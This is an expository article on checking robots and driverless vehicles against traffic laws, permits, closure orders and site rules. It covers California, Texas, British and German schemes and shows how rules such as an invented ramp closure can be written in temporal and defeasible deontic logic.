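# Checking Robots and Autonomous Vehicles Against Legal and Permit Rules

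## What compliance checking for robots involves

Deployment-compliance checking tests whether the laws, permits and orders that apply to a robot allow what it plans to do. The robot might be a driverless taxi choosing a freeway exit, a drone making a delivery, or a hospital cart waiting outside a ward. Most of the rules were written for people, who can read signs, remember the terms of their licence and follow a police officer's directions. For a robot, someone has to put the rules into a form that software can test, and the software also needs evidence about the robot's surroundings.

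Companies have long checked their own procedures against regulations. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) defines "regulatory compliance checking" as ensuring that business processes do not violate the regulations relevant to them. Vehicles on public roads are harder to check because, as Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, a driver's legal duties change with the scene and the place. Speed limits differ between cities in the same country, and whether a left turn is legal can depend on the signal, the road markings and the right of way together. Amended laws also take effect on particular dates, so correct software can become out of date from one day to the next.

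### Lawful and safe are different questions

Safety testing estimates how likely a robot is to do harm, and how much. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the car industry's usual definition of safety to the standard ISO 26262, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition does not consider whether a manoeuvre is lawful.

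An action can be safe, or at least safer than the alternative, and still be illegal. One American recall involved a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that such rolling stops make the roads safer on balance by reducing rear-end collisions. The system would still break traffic law by design, and its maker would risk a negligence claim if the car rolled past a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

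Behaviour can also be lawful but unsafe, though such cases are a little harder to document than to imagine. A car that drives through a green light may break no rule and still collide with someone running the red. But traffic codes also contain duties to yield, which make some apparently lawful accidents unlawful. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered an intersection on green and hit a fire truck crossing against the red with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. A separate rule required the robotaxi to yield to the fire truck despite the green light. A checker that held only the traffic-light rule would have approved the manoeuvre, so the crash is evidence about incomplete rule sets as much as about the gap between law and safety.

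California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, treats legal compliance and safety separately. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations require a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances. The manufacturer must separately certify that, based on its tests, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for public roads. The legal certification allows for conflicts between the two by making an exception for cases where departing from the rules is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer.

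Vehicles that drive competently can also break traffic laws often. Jian and colleagues put a compliance monitor aboard 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority. The organisers had built the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. A planner that checks only for free space would treat the road beyond a solid line as available, and the results support Jian and colleagues' conclusion that planning software should distinguish what is physically feasible from what is legally permissible.

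### Four kinds of rule

General law includes the traffic code, local ordinances and aviation rules for drones, and it binds everyone in a jurisdiction. A permit condition is a limit or duty that an authority attaches to a permit to operate, and it binds only the permit holder. Temporary orders apply for hours or weeks. The most common is the closure order, which closes a road or area. California also lets emergency officials send a message directing driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Site rules come from whoever runs a hospital, warehouse, port or campus.

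Any of these can contain a no-go rule, which forbids a robot to enter a place, either always or under stated conditions.

Site rules matter most for indoor robots, though they get the least attention in writing about cars. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose granting permission to work through a record that ties one identified robot to one class of task at one site. The same robot could then have broad freedom in a warehouse and very little in a care home. In their example, a resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch and hand over the medicine, but it isn't authorized to give medication, so it should decline and call a nurse. ARC comes from a company, Wybe Labs, and is still a proposal rather than a working certification scheme. It relies on an older, largely undisputed distinction between capability and permission.

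A robot has to satisfy every applicable rule at once, and the rules come from authorities that may not consult one another. For example, California's regulations for driverless trucks cover the case where a truck is too tall, long or heavy to legally take an official detour.

### The example of ramp R

One invented case will serve throughout. A robotaxi company operates under two texts:

> Permit: The holder may operate driverless vehicles on freeways, except in heavy fog.
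>
> Closure order: Ramp R is closed to all but work vehicles from 22:00 to 05:00 while closure signs are on display.

A human driver would find nothing difficult here. For a machine, nearly every phrase is a problem.

The permit doesn't define "heavy fog" numerically, so engineers who want software to test for fog have to choose their own thresholds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) includes fog in a formal description of operating conditions, with cut-offs at 4828.34 and 2615.18. The permit also doesn't specify whether the fog has to be around the car or somewhere on the road ahead.

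The phrase "on freeways" does not specify whether a ramp is part of the freeway. If it is not, the permit may not cover ramp R at any hour. The vehicle's map must also define "ramp R" as a specific stretch of road, with a line where the ramp begins.

"Work vehicles" are defined by their purpose, which isn't visible from the outside. A pickup truck with an amber light may or may not be a work vehicle, and it is unclear whether a robotaxi carrying a road worker to the site counts as one.

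The closure runs past midnight, so a program that checks for a time both later than 22:00 and earlier than 05:00 on the same day will never find one and will treat the ramp as open all night. The order also does not specify whether a car that enters at 21:59 and is still on the ramp at 22:00 is in violation.

The phrase "while closure signs are on display" means that the scheduled hours alone do not close the ramp. The signs must also be up, and no database can guarantee that. A sign may have fallen over or be missing, and a car choosing its exit a mile away cannot detect whether it is up.

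### The operational design domain

The fog exception resembles a concept engineers already use, the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is designed or permitted to work. Technical definitions usually cover only the conditions the system is designed for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard wording, which refers to the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations, adopted in April 2026, use almost the same language.

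A permit turns this engineering description into a legal limit. In California, the manufacturer specifies the domain in its permit application and certifies that its vehicles are designed to be unable to drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also disclose conditions, such as fog and construction zones, that the system cannot handle reliably.

A pilot can enforce such a limit by looking at the weather and deciding not to fly. Koopman and Widen argue that without a human operator this judgement falls by default to the vehicle, which must not start a trip outside its domain and must also cope with a sudden downpour when the forecast was sunny. How well it can do so depends on how well the domain is described. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) says the concept of a domain is not well defined, because it can mean anything from the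 conditions engineers ideally expect to those they can actually specify. The paper adds that developers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain fully.

A trip can stay inside the domain and still be unlawful. For example, on a clear night ramp R may be well within the robotaxi's design limits but closed.

### From legal text to log

A rule passes through six stages on its way from the authority that issues it to the record of what a robot did.

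1. The legal text is the statute, permit, order or site rule as its issuer wrote it.
2. The formal rule restates that text in a logic or programming language with exact meaning. This step breaks the text into legal conditions, statements such as "the road is closed" whose truth decides whether the rule applies or whether someone has broken it.
3. The rule record is a data entry that states the rule, where and when it applies and to whom, its exceptions, and its legal source. Jian and colleagues built something close to this by attaching required and forbidden behaviours to the roads of a digital map, covering more than 1,500 kilometres in nine robotaxi regions of the United States and China.
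4. The run-time check compares the record with the evidence while the robot is operating. It can find compliance or a violation. It can also return "unknown", when the available evidence shows neither.
5. The action follows from the result. If the robot cannot show that its plan is allowed, it takes a fallback action, such as rerouting, stopping safely or asking a person.
6. The log preserves what happened and on what grounds. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, give the example of an entry noting that a vehicle crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle.

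Not every system has all six. Manas and colleagues also survey designs where a language model reads the relevant statute during the drive and advises the vehicle directly, without using a formal rule.

The stages differ in how far a machine can be trusted with them. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025), a paper on a programming language for legal norms, separates three activities that lawyers perform. Interpretation settles what the text means. Qualification settles what the facts of a case count as under the text, such as whether a pickup is a "work vehicle". Assessment compares the qualified facts with the interpreted text. Interpretation and qualification are subjective, and people go to court over them. Assessment can be exact, but only once the other two have given it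 definite inputs. If the person who formalised the closure order handled midnight incorrectly, the robotaxi will still drive up a closed ramp even if every later stage works perfectly.

### Four times to check

Before deployment, a manufacturer or regulator examines the design. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new international regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

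Before a trip, the operator or the vehicle compares the planned route and hours with the permit and any known closures. Before each manoeuvre, the vehicle checks whether the rules allow it. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that recognises a no-passing zone and removes overtaking from its options. After an event, investigators or the company review the logs. In California, a police officer can also issue the manufacturer a notice alleging that its vehicle broke a traffic rule while driving itself.

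Work on business software generally recognises three times for checking compliance rather than four: design time, run time and auditing. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) suggested that checking at design time might be enough for some processes. If software carries out every task exactly as designed, a compliant design guarantees that every run complies, and later checks may become unnecessary. This argument does not apply to driverless cars, even though they are highly automated, because the road is not part of the design. At ramp R, for example, a contractor puts out the signs on a separate schedule.

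Design-time checking can also scale poorly. According to *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), when rules depend on data, a full check in advance may have to test the process against every possible value, whereas a check during operation needs only the current ones. The review also notes that any change to the regulations or the process can undo compliance, so a result from before deployment may no longer hold after such a change.

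Checks after the event would still be needed even if the checks beforehand were excellent. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no system can prevent every violation by design, because people interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and some duties require human acts that software cannot force. They conclude that a system must be able to observe and respond to violations.

### What "compliance copilot" means

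Much of the work in this chain is finding the rules that apply and rewriting them. A compliance copilot is software, usually built on a language model, that helps people do this and turn the results into rule records. The term is used loosely and is not an established product category.

Tools that do part of compliance checking differ considerably in what they do. The drone regulation assistant in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) retrieves passages from official documents, answers with citations and leaves all decisions to human reviewers. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so that a computer can execute them. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) turns regulations into code that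 assesses individual cases, and warns that translation into symbolic rules is still error-prone.

Some products called "Copilot" are less closely related to checking robots against rules. Microsoft's *Stay up to date with changing regulations* presents Copilot as a way for government compliance teams to track and summarise new rules. The "RobOps Copilot" from InOrbit, which makes software for managing robot fleets, uses camera images to work out why a robot has slowed down, such as a fallen box or a misplaced pallet, but does not check legal rules.

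## What permits, traffic laws and site rules require

Unlike the invented one-sentence permit for ramp R, real permission schemes run to dozens of pages, and California's is among the most detailed. In April 2026, the state's DMV adopted a new version that gave robotaxi companies new duties and, for the first time, let companies apply to run automated vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), an earlier step in the same rulemaking, describes California as the only state that explicitly banned such vehicles at the time.

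### California's three permits

In California, a company moves through three permits in order. The first allows testing with a driver behind the wheel, the second allows testing without one, and the third, the deployment permit, covers operation outside a testing programme. According to the California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage with light vehicles and 500,000 with heavy ones. Up to 400,000 of the heavy-vehicle miles may come from outside California.

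The rules for a vehicle depend on the stage its maker has reached. During testing, a company may not charge members of the public for rides, although truck makers may take payment for hauling goods under the 2025 notice. An otherwise legal robotaxi trip can therefore be illegal because the passenger paid. Cameras and radar cannot detect payment, so a checker would have to get that information from the booking system.

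Under the California DMV's deployment regulations, a company applying for a deployment permit must describe how its system identifies weather bad enough that the vehicle must stop. It must also notify local authorities of the days and hours of operation and list every public road in their area that its vehicles will use. The company needs approval for an amended application before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph. A rise of exactly 15 mph does not require approval, and boundary cases like this are easy to miss when someone turns a rule into code.

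The company must also certify that it will update its driving system by the date any relevant change to the Vehicle Code or a local ordinance takes effect. A company whose fleet operates in twenty cities therefore has to track ordinance changes in each of them.

### Loads a truck may not carry

California bars automated vehicles from moving household goods for a licensed mover, carrying oversize loads that need a special permit, and hauling bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement on the driver's licence. It also bars them from carrying hazardous materials, but only when federal rules require the vehicle to display a placard, the diamond-shaped warning sign seen on fuel and chemical trucks.

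The California DMV added the placard test late in its rulemaking. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains each change, records that the earlier wording could have covered routine goods such as household cleaning materials. The DMV narrowed the ban to loads that need a placard by changing which section of the Vehicle Code it cited.

This rule forbids loads that legally require a placard, whether or not one is displayed. The check should therefore use the shipping papers and be done at the loading dock, before the trip. A camera pointed at the trailer would miss a forbidden load if the loader forgot the placard.

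### Narrowing a permit after it is issued

The DMV can restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. The press release lists possible limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The regulation lists limits on the daily fleet size in an area, the operational design domain (such as area, road type and weather) and the hours of operation, as well as a requirement to put a test driver or support worker in the vehicle. Speed is not on this list, but the restrictions "may include, but are not limited to" those named, so the DMV can presumably limit speed too. A compliance copilot based only on the press release would have no place in its rule records for hours or for a human on board.

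Fleet limits are also hard to check, because a car's own sensors can't detect how many of the company's cars are in an area. Only the company's dispatch system has that count. Suppose the DMV allowed a company 50 cars downtown at night. The fifty-first car to enter would break the restriction even if it drove as well as the other fifty.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before imposing a restriction, but it can impose one immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

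### The "direct route" clause

A short phrase in the truck rules can take a lot of work to check. Heavy automated trucks may not use local roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less unless those roads "fall within a direct route" between certain facilities: hubs, carrier and shipper facilities, distribution centres, fuel or charging stations, maintenance facilities, terminals and "other non-residential facilities". The roads must also be open to vehicles of that weight class. The DMV said it was concerned about the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores.

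The clause went through several versions. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that a 2024 draft would have confined automated trucks to frontage roads and roads posted at 50 mph or more. By April 2025 the DMV had moved to the 25 mph threshold, with an exception for local roads on the "shortest distance to freeways" from a hub or similar facility. Manufacturers would also have had to give the DMV their specific routes and identify the local roads on them.

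The final version dropped both the freeway test and the requirement to submit every route. Commenters had objected that these requirements were not feasible. A truck shuttling between two warehouses in the same industrial district may never need a freeway, and a list of every route would be burdensome to maintain as operations grew. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), a business association, welcomed both changes in its comments on the revised text but still objected to what it called differential treatment. The DMV said it would replace the list with the company's safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), regular operating data, and its own power to demand information about particular incidents.

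A company applying for deployment must still send local authorities the list of public roads described above, with a copy to the DMV. Because the list doesn't give routes, it can show that trucks will use Elm Street without showing which trips will take them there.

#### What "direct" means

The California DMV defines a direct route as "the most efficient path of travel between two designated locations". It considers a route direct if it follows a "generally linear or geographically logical path" and has no detours or stops except those required for regulatory compliance, safety or vehicle servicing.

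These are two different tests, because several paths can be geographically logical but only one can be the most efficient, barring a tie. The *Final Statement of Reasons* describes acceptable routes as "the most linear, geographically logical, and efficient", with "and" where the definition has "or". The definition also doesn't specify whether efficiency means distance, time or fuel.

The choice of measure can decide whether a trip is legal. A truck going from a distribution centre to a charging station might have two possible paths, one of 4.0 miles along a local road posted at 25 mph and the other of 4.6 miles along a main road posted at 40 mph. At the posted speeds, the local road takes 9.6 minutes and the main road 6.9. A checker that measures efficiency by distance will approve the local road, but one that uses time will reject it. Both paths probably pass the looser "geographically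 logical" test.

The 2025 version would have been easier to program. Any mapping system can compute a shortest route, and if the DMV had kept the list of routes, part of the check could have been a simple look-up. That version would not necessarily have been a better rule, since the shortest way to a freeway might run past a school. The state chose a somewhat less exact standard that companies could accept, which makes the checker harder to write.

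#### The other conditions in the clause

Other terms besides "direct" also need a definite meaning. The clause applies to vehicles by their weight rating, so a truck can count as heavy even when empty. "Local roads" are those that provide primary access to homes, businesses, farms and other local areas. This definition is based on function and may not match the road classes in a digital map.

The word "posted" also creates a problem, because California's Vehicle Code sets a default limit of 25 mph in many residential districts, whether or not there is a sign. Read literally, the clause would leave out a residential street with no sign, which is the sort of street the DMV wanted to protect. A cautious company would treat the default limit as if it were posted.

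In the definition of a direct route, the word "detours" seems to have its everyday meaning of straying from the obvious path. Elsewhere in the regulations, a detour is an official route that an agency sets up around a closed street. A language model told to use defined terms consistently could therefore mistranslate the definition as a rule about road closures.

The clause alone also does not make clear whether it binds a truck with a safety driver on board. The sentence about 25 mph roads does not mention drivers. The sentence before it limits "driverless testing and deployment", and the *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the speed restriction the same scope. On that reading, testing with a safety driver is exempt. But the provisions that follow include instructions for a driver to take over when there is a detour, which suggests they were meant for at least some trucks with drivers.

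Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles by late September, with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). If the DMV's reading is right, those trucks can ignore the direct-route clause for now. Because the lawsuit could lead to the rules being repealed, a rule record also needs to show whether each rule is still in force.

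#### When the road ahead is closed

More conditions apply when a truck has to leave its planned route. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that a detour may lie outside the truck's operational design domain, in which case the truck may need to stop safely instead. If nobody is in the truck, a remote worker must follow the directions of police or traffic controllers. That worker must not choose a detour using only a consumer mapping program such as Google Maps, because these programs don't show which roads are legal for a truck of that size.

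The regulations distinguish official detours from "alternate routes", which authorities open during an emergency and may include roads that are normally illegal for large trucks. A driverless truck may take an alternate route only when it has to keep moving for safety, not to deliver its load on time. Whether a turn is lawful can therefore depend on the reason for it. A checker cannot determine that reason from the truck's position and speed, so the remote worker would have to record it.

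### Texas asks for much less

Texas began enforcing its own authorization rules on 28 May 2026. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to get state authorization before carrying goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. The company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, have a recording device, meet federal standards, and are registered and insured. It must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve any complete application.

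The statute sets no minimum test mileage and does not require the company to submit an operational design domain or a list of roads. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* adds that the authorization is free and does not expire. The state can restrict or suspend it on safety grounds only if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem.

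The Texas permit is almost trivial to write as a rule record, because the main condition is whether the authorization is active for the vehicle. Texas does not set separate limits for each company. A robotaxi's driving is not much easier to check there, however, because the traffic laws still apply in full, and they contain most of the difficult conditions about signals, signs and right of way.

Texas also bars cities and other political subdivisions from imposing any regulation "related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle". Yet the same law requires automated commercial vehicles to follow local rules that govern commercial vehicles generally, except those that by their nature apply only to a human driver. A city ordinance keeping all heavy trucks off a residential street would therefore seem to bind a driverless truck, while one aimed only at driverless trucks would be invalid.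 It is harder to classify a rule requiring someone to place warning triangles behind a stopped truck. It looks like a rule for humans, but its purpose is to warn other traffic, which still needs the warning when the truck has no driver.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to be authorized only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard applies to the vehicle's design, and each infraction is still an infraction, so a check during the drive cannot approve an illegal turn just because the car rarely makes one.

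The Act also created a permit for automated passenger services, which specifies the area, the vehicles and the period. A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. British cities therefore have a say over these services, unlike Texan cities, and a robotaxi may lose its permission when it crosses a licensing boundary, even if the road is the same on both sides.

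Under 2021 amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority designated by the state (the *Land*) approves the defined operating area. Even a vehicle that is technically fit to drive anywhere in the country may drive itself on public roads only within its approved area. This location condition is relatively easy to check because a map can record the boundary.

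German law also prescribes what a vehicle must do when it could continue only by breaking traffic law. It must put itself into a minimal-risk state, normally a safe stop. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one. Most other schemes give engineers more freedom to choose the fallback action.

### Pavements and hospital corridors

Small delivery robots fall under a different kind of permit, often issued by a city, and the terms can be very restrictive. San Francisco's December 2017 ordinance allowed only testing, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city, and limited their speed to 3 mph. The robots had to stay on pavements at least six feet wide in industrial districts, with a human operator within 30 feet.

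Of those numbers, speed is easy to check, but the distance to the operator is easy to check only if the operator carries something the robot can locate. The citywide cap covers competitors' robots too, so a company has to rely on the city not to issue too many permits.

Hospitals that follow the American College of Radiology's safety guidance divide their magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) departments into four zones, and Zone IV is the scanner room. The magnet in most scanners is always on and can pull a steel object across the room with lethal force. A delivery robot with a steel frame must therefore stay out even when the room is empty and the door is open.

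Whether this no-go rule applies depends on what the robot is made of. Equipment tested and labelled as safe near the magnet may go in. The load matters too, because a suitable cart carrying an ordinary oxygen cylinder would be just as dangerous as an unsuitable cart.

### Sorting conditions by content

Laws and permits group their conditions by subject or by the authority that imposes them. For building a checker, it is more useful to group them by what each one regulates, because that largely determines where the evidence will come from. The examples below are all from California's 2026 rules.

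| Kind of condition | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Heavy driverless trucks stay off local roads posted at 25 mph or less, except on a direct route | A map with posted limits, plus the start and end of the trip |
| Time | Vehicles keep to the days and hours in the approved permit | A clock and the current permit |
| Vehicle or load | No hazardous load that requires a placard | Shipping papers |
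| Surroundings | No automated driving in weather outside the operational design domain | Sensors, forecasts and a definite threshold |
| Conduct | Heavy trucks stop at highway patrol weigh stations | The truck's route, the station's signs and a record of the stop |
| Duty to respond or report | Staff answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds | The company's telephone records |

These kinds of rules overlap. The direct-route clause is listed under place, but it also depends on the vehicle's weight rating and the kind of facility at each end of the trip. The rule about alternate routes concerns conduct, but it depends on the purpose of the movement. Someone who looks only for the kind of evidence that a rule's heading suggests will misapply the rule.

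Unlike the other rules, duties to respond and report bind the company, and the car can do nothing to fulfil them. They still affect whether the car should be on the road. California requires companies to staff the emergency telephone line for light driverless vehicles whenever a vehicle is on a public road. If nobody is staffing the line, every car in the fleet that is on the road is out of compliance, so a sensible pre-trip check would include the staff rota. Reporting duties, such as the quarterly reports on vehicles that got stuck in traffic lanes, don't affect individual manoeuvres in the same way, but a missed report can put the permit at risk. Notices of noncompliance from police and emergency messages that clear vehicles from an area trigger further duties with their own deadlines.

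### When state, city and site rules all apply

Under California's regulations, an automated-vehicle permit does not replace any other licence or permit. A robotaxi company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and a trucking company needs the usual motor carrier permit. These permissions can depend on one another. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group urged the DMV not to suspend an automated-vehicle permit automatically because of a related suspension, for example over a carrier's maintenance. The adopted rules allow the DMV to act immediately in such a case but do not require it to. A checker that looked only at the automated-vehicle permit could therefore miss a related suspension that puts that permit at risk.

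A robot has to satisfy every applicable rule at once, so the first step is to establish which rules are valid and apply. In Texas, that means checking whether a city had the power to make the rule, which reading the ordinance won't answer. A permit to use public roads gives no right to enter private land, so the operator of a warehouse yard can turn away a truck that the state has approved.

Rules that are each easy to follow can together leave no lawful option. Suppose a driverless truck in California reaches a distribution centre at 05:40, by a direct route along a 25 mph street. The yard does not admit trucks before 06:00, and a city ordinance forbids heavy trucks to park on the street overnight. Circling the block would take the truck off its direct route. Waiting at the kerb would break the parking rule, and the stop would not be required for safety, servicing or regulatory compliance.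 A check before departure could have avoided the problem by delaying the truck twenty minutes, but only if the yard's opening time was in the same set of records as the state regulation and the parking ordinance.

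## Writing legal rules in formal logic

Researchers have been writing traffic rules in formal logic by hand for more than a decade, so that computers can test them exactly. As early as 1986, a group of computer scientists wrote the British Nationality Act as a Prolog program. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues saw no comparable breakthrough in formalizing law in the three decades since.

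### From a sentence to a formula

Germany's Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used a fairly typical method to translate this and other duties for German motorways into logical formulas.

They first split the paragraph of the regulation into two rules, because it contains both the duty and a restriction on when a driver may brake. They then restated each rule in plain language, which lets lawyers check it before it is written in formal logic.

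Each term then needed a definition. One car is "behind" another if the two share a lane and the front of the first is behind the rear of the second. A car straddling a lane line counts as being in both lanes, so it has to keep its distance in each.

The regulation gives no distance in metres. The researchers used a formula from physics:

> safe distance = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v·t

Here v and a are the speed and maximum braking of the rear car, u and b are those of the front car, and t is the rear car's reaction time. The first term is the distance the rear car needs to stop once it brakes. The second is the distance the front car covers while stopping, and the third is the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake.

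Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, the formula requires a gap of about 11 metres. A reaction time of one second, which Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) used in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, would raise the gap to 32 metres. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 metres here. A computer can check exactly whether a car keeps any of these gaps, but the check doesn't show which gap a court would accept.

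A safe-distance rule needs an exception for when another car cuts in, because the driver behind is then too close through no fault of their own. Maierhofer and colleagues allow that driver three seconds to restore the gap. This time limit is another setting they chose.

Finally, researchers run the formulas on recorded traffic. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their definitions this way, and they note that if a rule is broken nearly 100% of the time, its formula is probably faulty. Lower rates are harder to interpret, because the recordings alone don't show whether drivers broke the law or the formula misstates it.

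Rizaldi and colleagues divide the work of formalizing a legal rule into two parts. "Codification" turns the sentence into a logical structure, and "concretisation" gives each term in it a measurable meaning. They consider concretisation harder, and the following-distance rule supports their view. Its structure is a simple "if", but the required distance depends on assumptions about brakes and reaction times.

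### Ramp R in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a logic for statements about order and time. It starts from simple statements, such as "the vehicle is on ramp R", that are either true or false at each moment. Symbols then combine them:

| Symbol | Read aloud as |
|---|---|
| ¬ | "not" |
| ∧ | "and" |
| ∨ | "or" |
| → | "if … then" |
| G | "at every moment from now on" |
| F | "at some moment from now on" |
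| P | "at the previous moment" |
| U | "until" |

The closure order for ramp R closes it to all but work vehicles from 22:00 to 05:00 while closure signs are on display. One translation is:

> G ( night ∧ signs ∧ ¬work → ¬on_R )

Aloud, this is "At every moment from now on, if it is night and the signs are up and the vehicle is not a work vehicle, then the vehicle is not on ramp R." The word "night" needs its own definition:

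> night = (time ≥ 22:00) ∨ (time < 05:00)

The "or" in the middle fixes the midnight problem, and a reviewer can check it in a single line.

The formula also settles the case of the car that enters at 21:59, perhaps too harshly. If the car is still on the ramp at 22:00, it is in violation. An engineer who thinks the order only forbids entering the ramp could write this instead:

> G ( night ∧ signs ∧ ¬work → ¬( on_R ∧ P ¬on_R ) )

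The last part describes a vehicle that is on the ramp now and was not on it at the previous moment, which is what entering means. This version lets the 21:59 car finish its trip, but it would also let the car park on the ramp until morning. Closing that gap takes metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the symbols:

> G ( night ∧ signs ∧ ¬work ∧ on_R → F[0,60] ¬on_R )

Under this rule, any ordinary vehicle on the closed ramp must be off it at some moment within the next 60 seconds. Combined with the ban on entering, this gives a sensible result. But the engineer made up the 60-second figure, and the road authority might prefer 30 seconds or none.

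Some versions of temporal logic, such as the signal temporal logic that Manas and colleagues describe, can also measure by how much a vehicle satisfies or breaks a rule. A planner could use that measurement to prefer a path with two metres to spare over one with ten centimetres.

The main weakness of the ramp R formulas is that they don't represent the exception as a permission. A work vehicle complies only because "¬work" is false, so the rule does not apply to it. If the authority later exempts ambulances, someone has to add "∧ ¬ambulance" to the formula. One more condition is easy to add, but a rule can have several exceptions, some with exceptions of their own. The ban on passing on the right that Esterle and colleagues formalized has exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, and the exception for built-up areas does not itself apply on motorways.

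### Ramp R in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions more naturally. "Deontic" means that it has operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. The operators are related. Forbidding an action is the same as making it obligatory not to do it, and an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. In this logic the order becomes:

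> r1: night, signs ⇒ Forbidden(drive on R)
>
> r2: work ⇒ Permitted(drive on R)
>
> r2 > r1

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to". The first line means "If it is night and the signs are up, driving on ramp R is normally forbidden." The second means "If the vehicle is a work vehicle, driving on ramp R is normally permitted." The third means "Where these two rules conflict, r2 takes precedence."

Exempting ambulances now requires adding a rule and a priority, without changing r1 or r2. But if the police close the ramp to everyone after a crash, the new prohibition conflicts with the work-vehicle permission, and someone has to state which one is stronger. In temporal logic, no one has to make this decision, because a second formula forbidding all vehicles applies alongside the first.

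The two versions also differ when information is missing. Suppose a vehicle drives onto ramp R at 23:00:

| What the checker knows | Temporal formula | Defeasible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Signs are up, ordinary vehicle | Violation | Forbidden |
| Signs are up, work vehicle | No violation | Permitted |
| Signs are up, type of vehicle unknown | No result | Forbidden |
| No information on signs, ordinary vehicle | No result | Not forbidden |

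The standard temporal formula requires a "true" or "false" value for every condition, while the defeasible rules can work with whatever facts are available. This is useful in the third row, since an exemption should apply only when the vehicle is shown to qualify. It is dangerous in the fourth row, because the prohibition no longer applies if a camera fails to detect the sign. An engineer would have to add a rule for undetected signs.

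*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a simulated case. An automated car wants to overtake a long vehicle that is turning right. The system forbids this because it has no fact stating that the car has a clear view of approaching traffic. Once the researchers add that fact, the system permits the manoeuvre.

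Basic defeasible logic has no symbol for "at the previous moment" or "within 60 seconds", so another program has to work out whether a vehicle is entering the ramp or was already there. Bhuiyan and colleagues' simulator supplies a new set of facts every 0.05 seconds, and the logic works on one set at a time. A checker could use temporal logic to establish what the vehicle did and defeasible rules to decide whether that was allowed.

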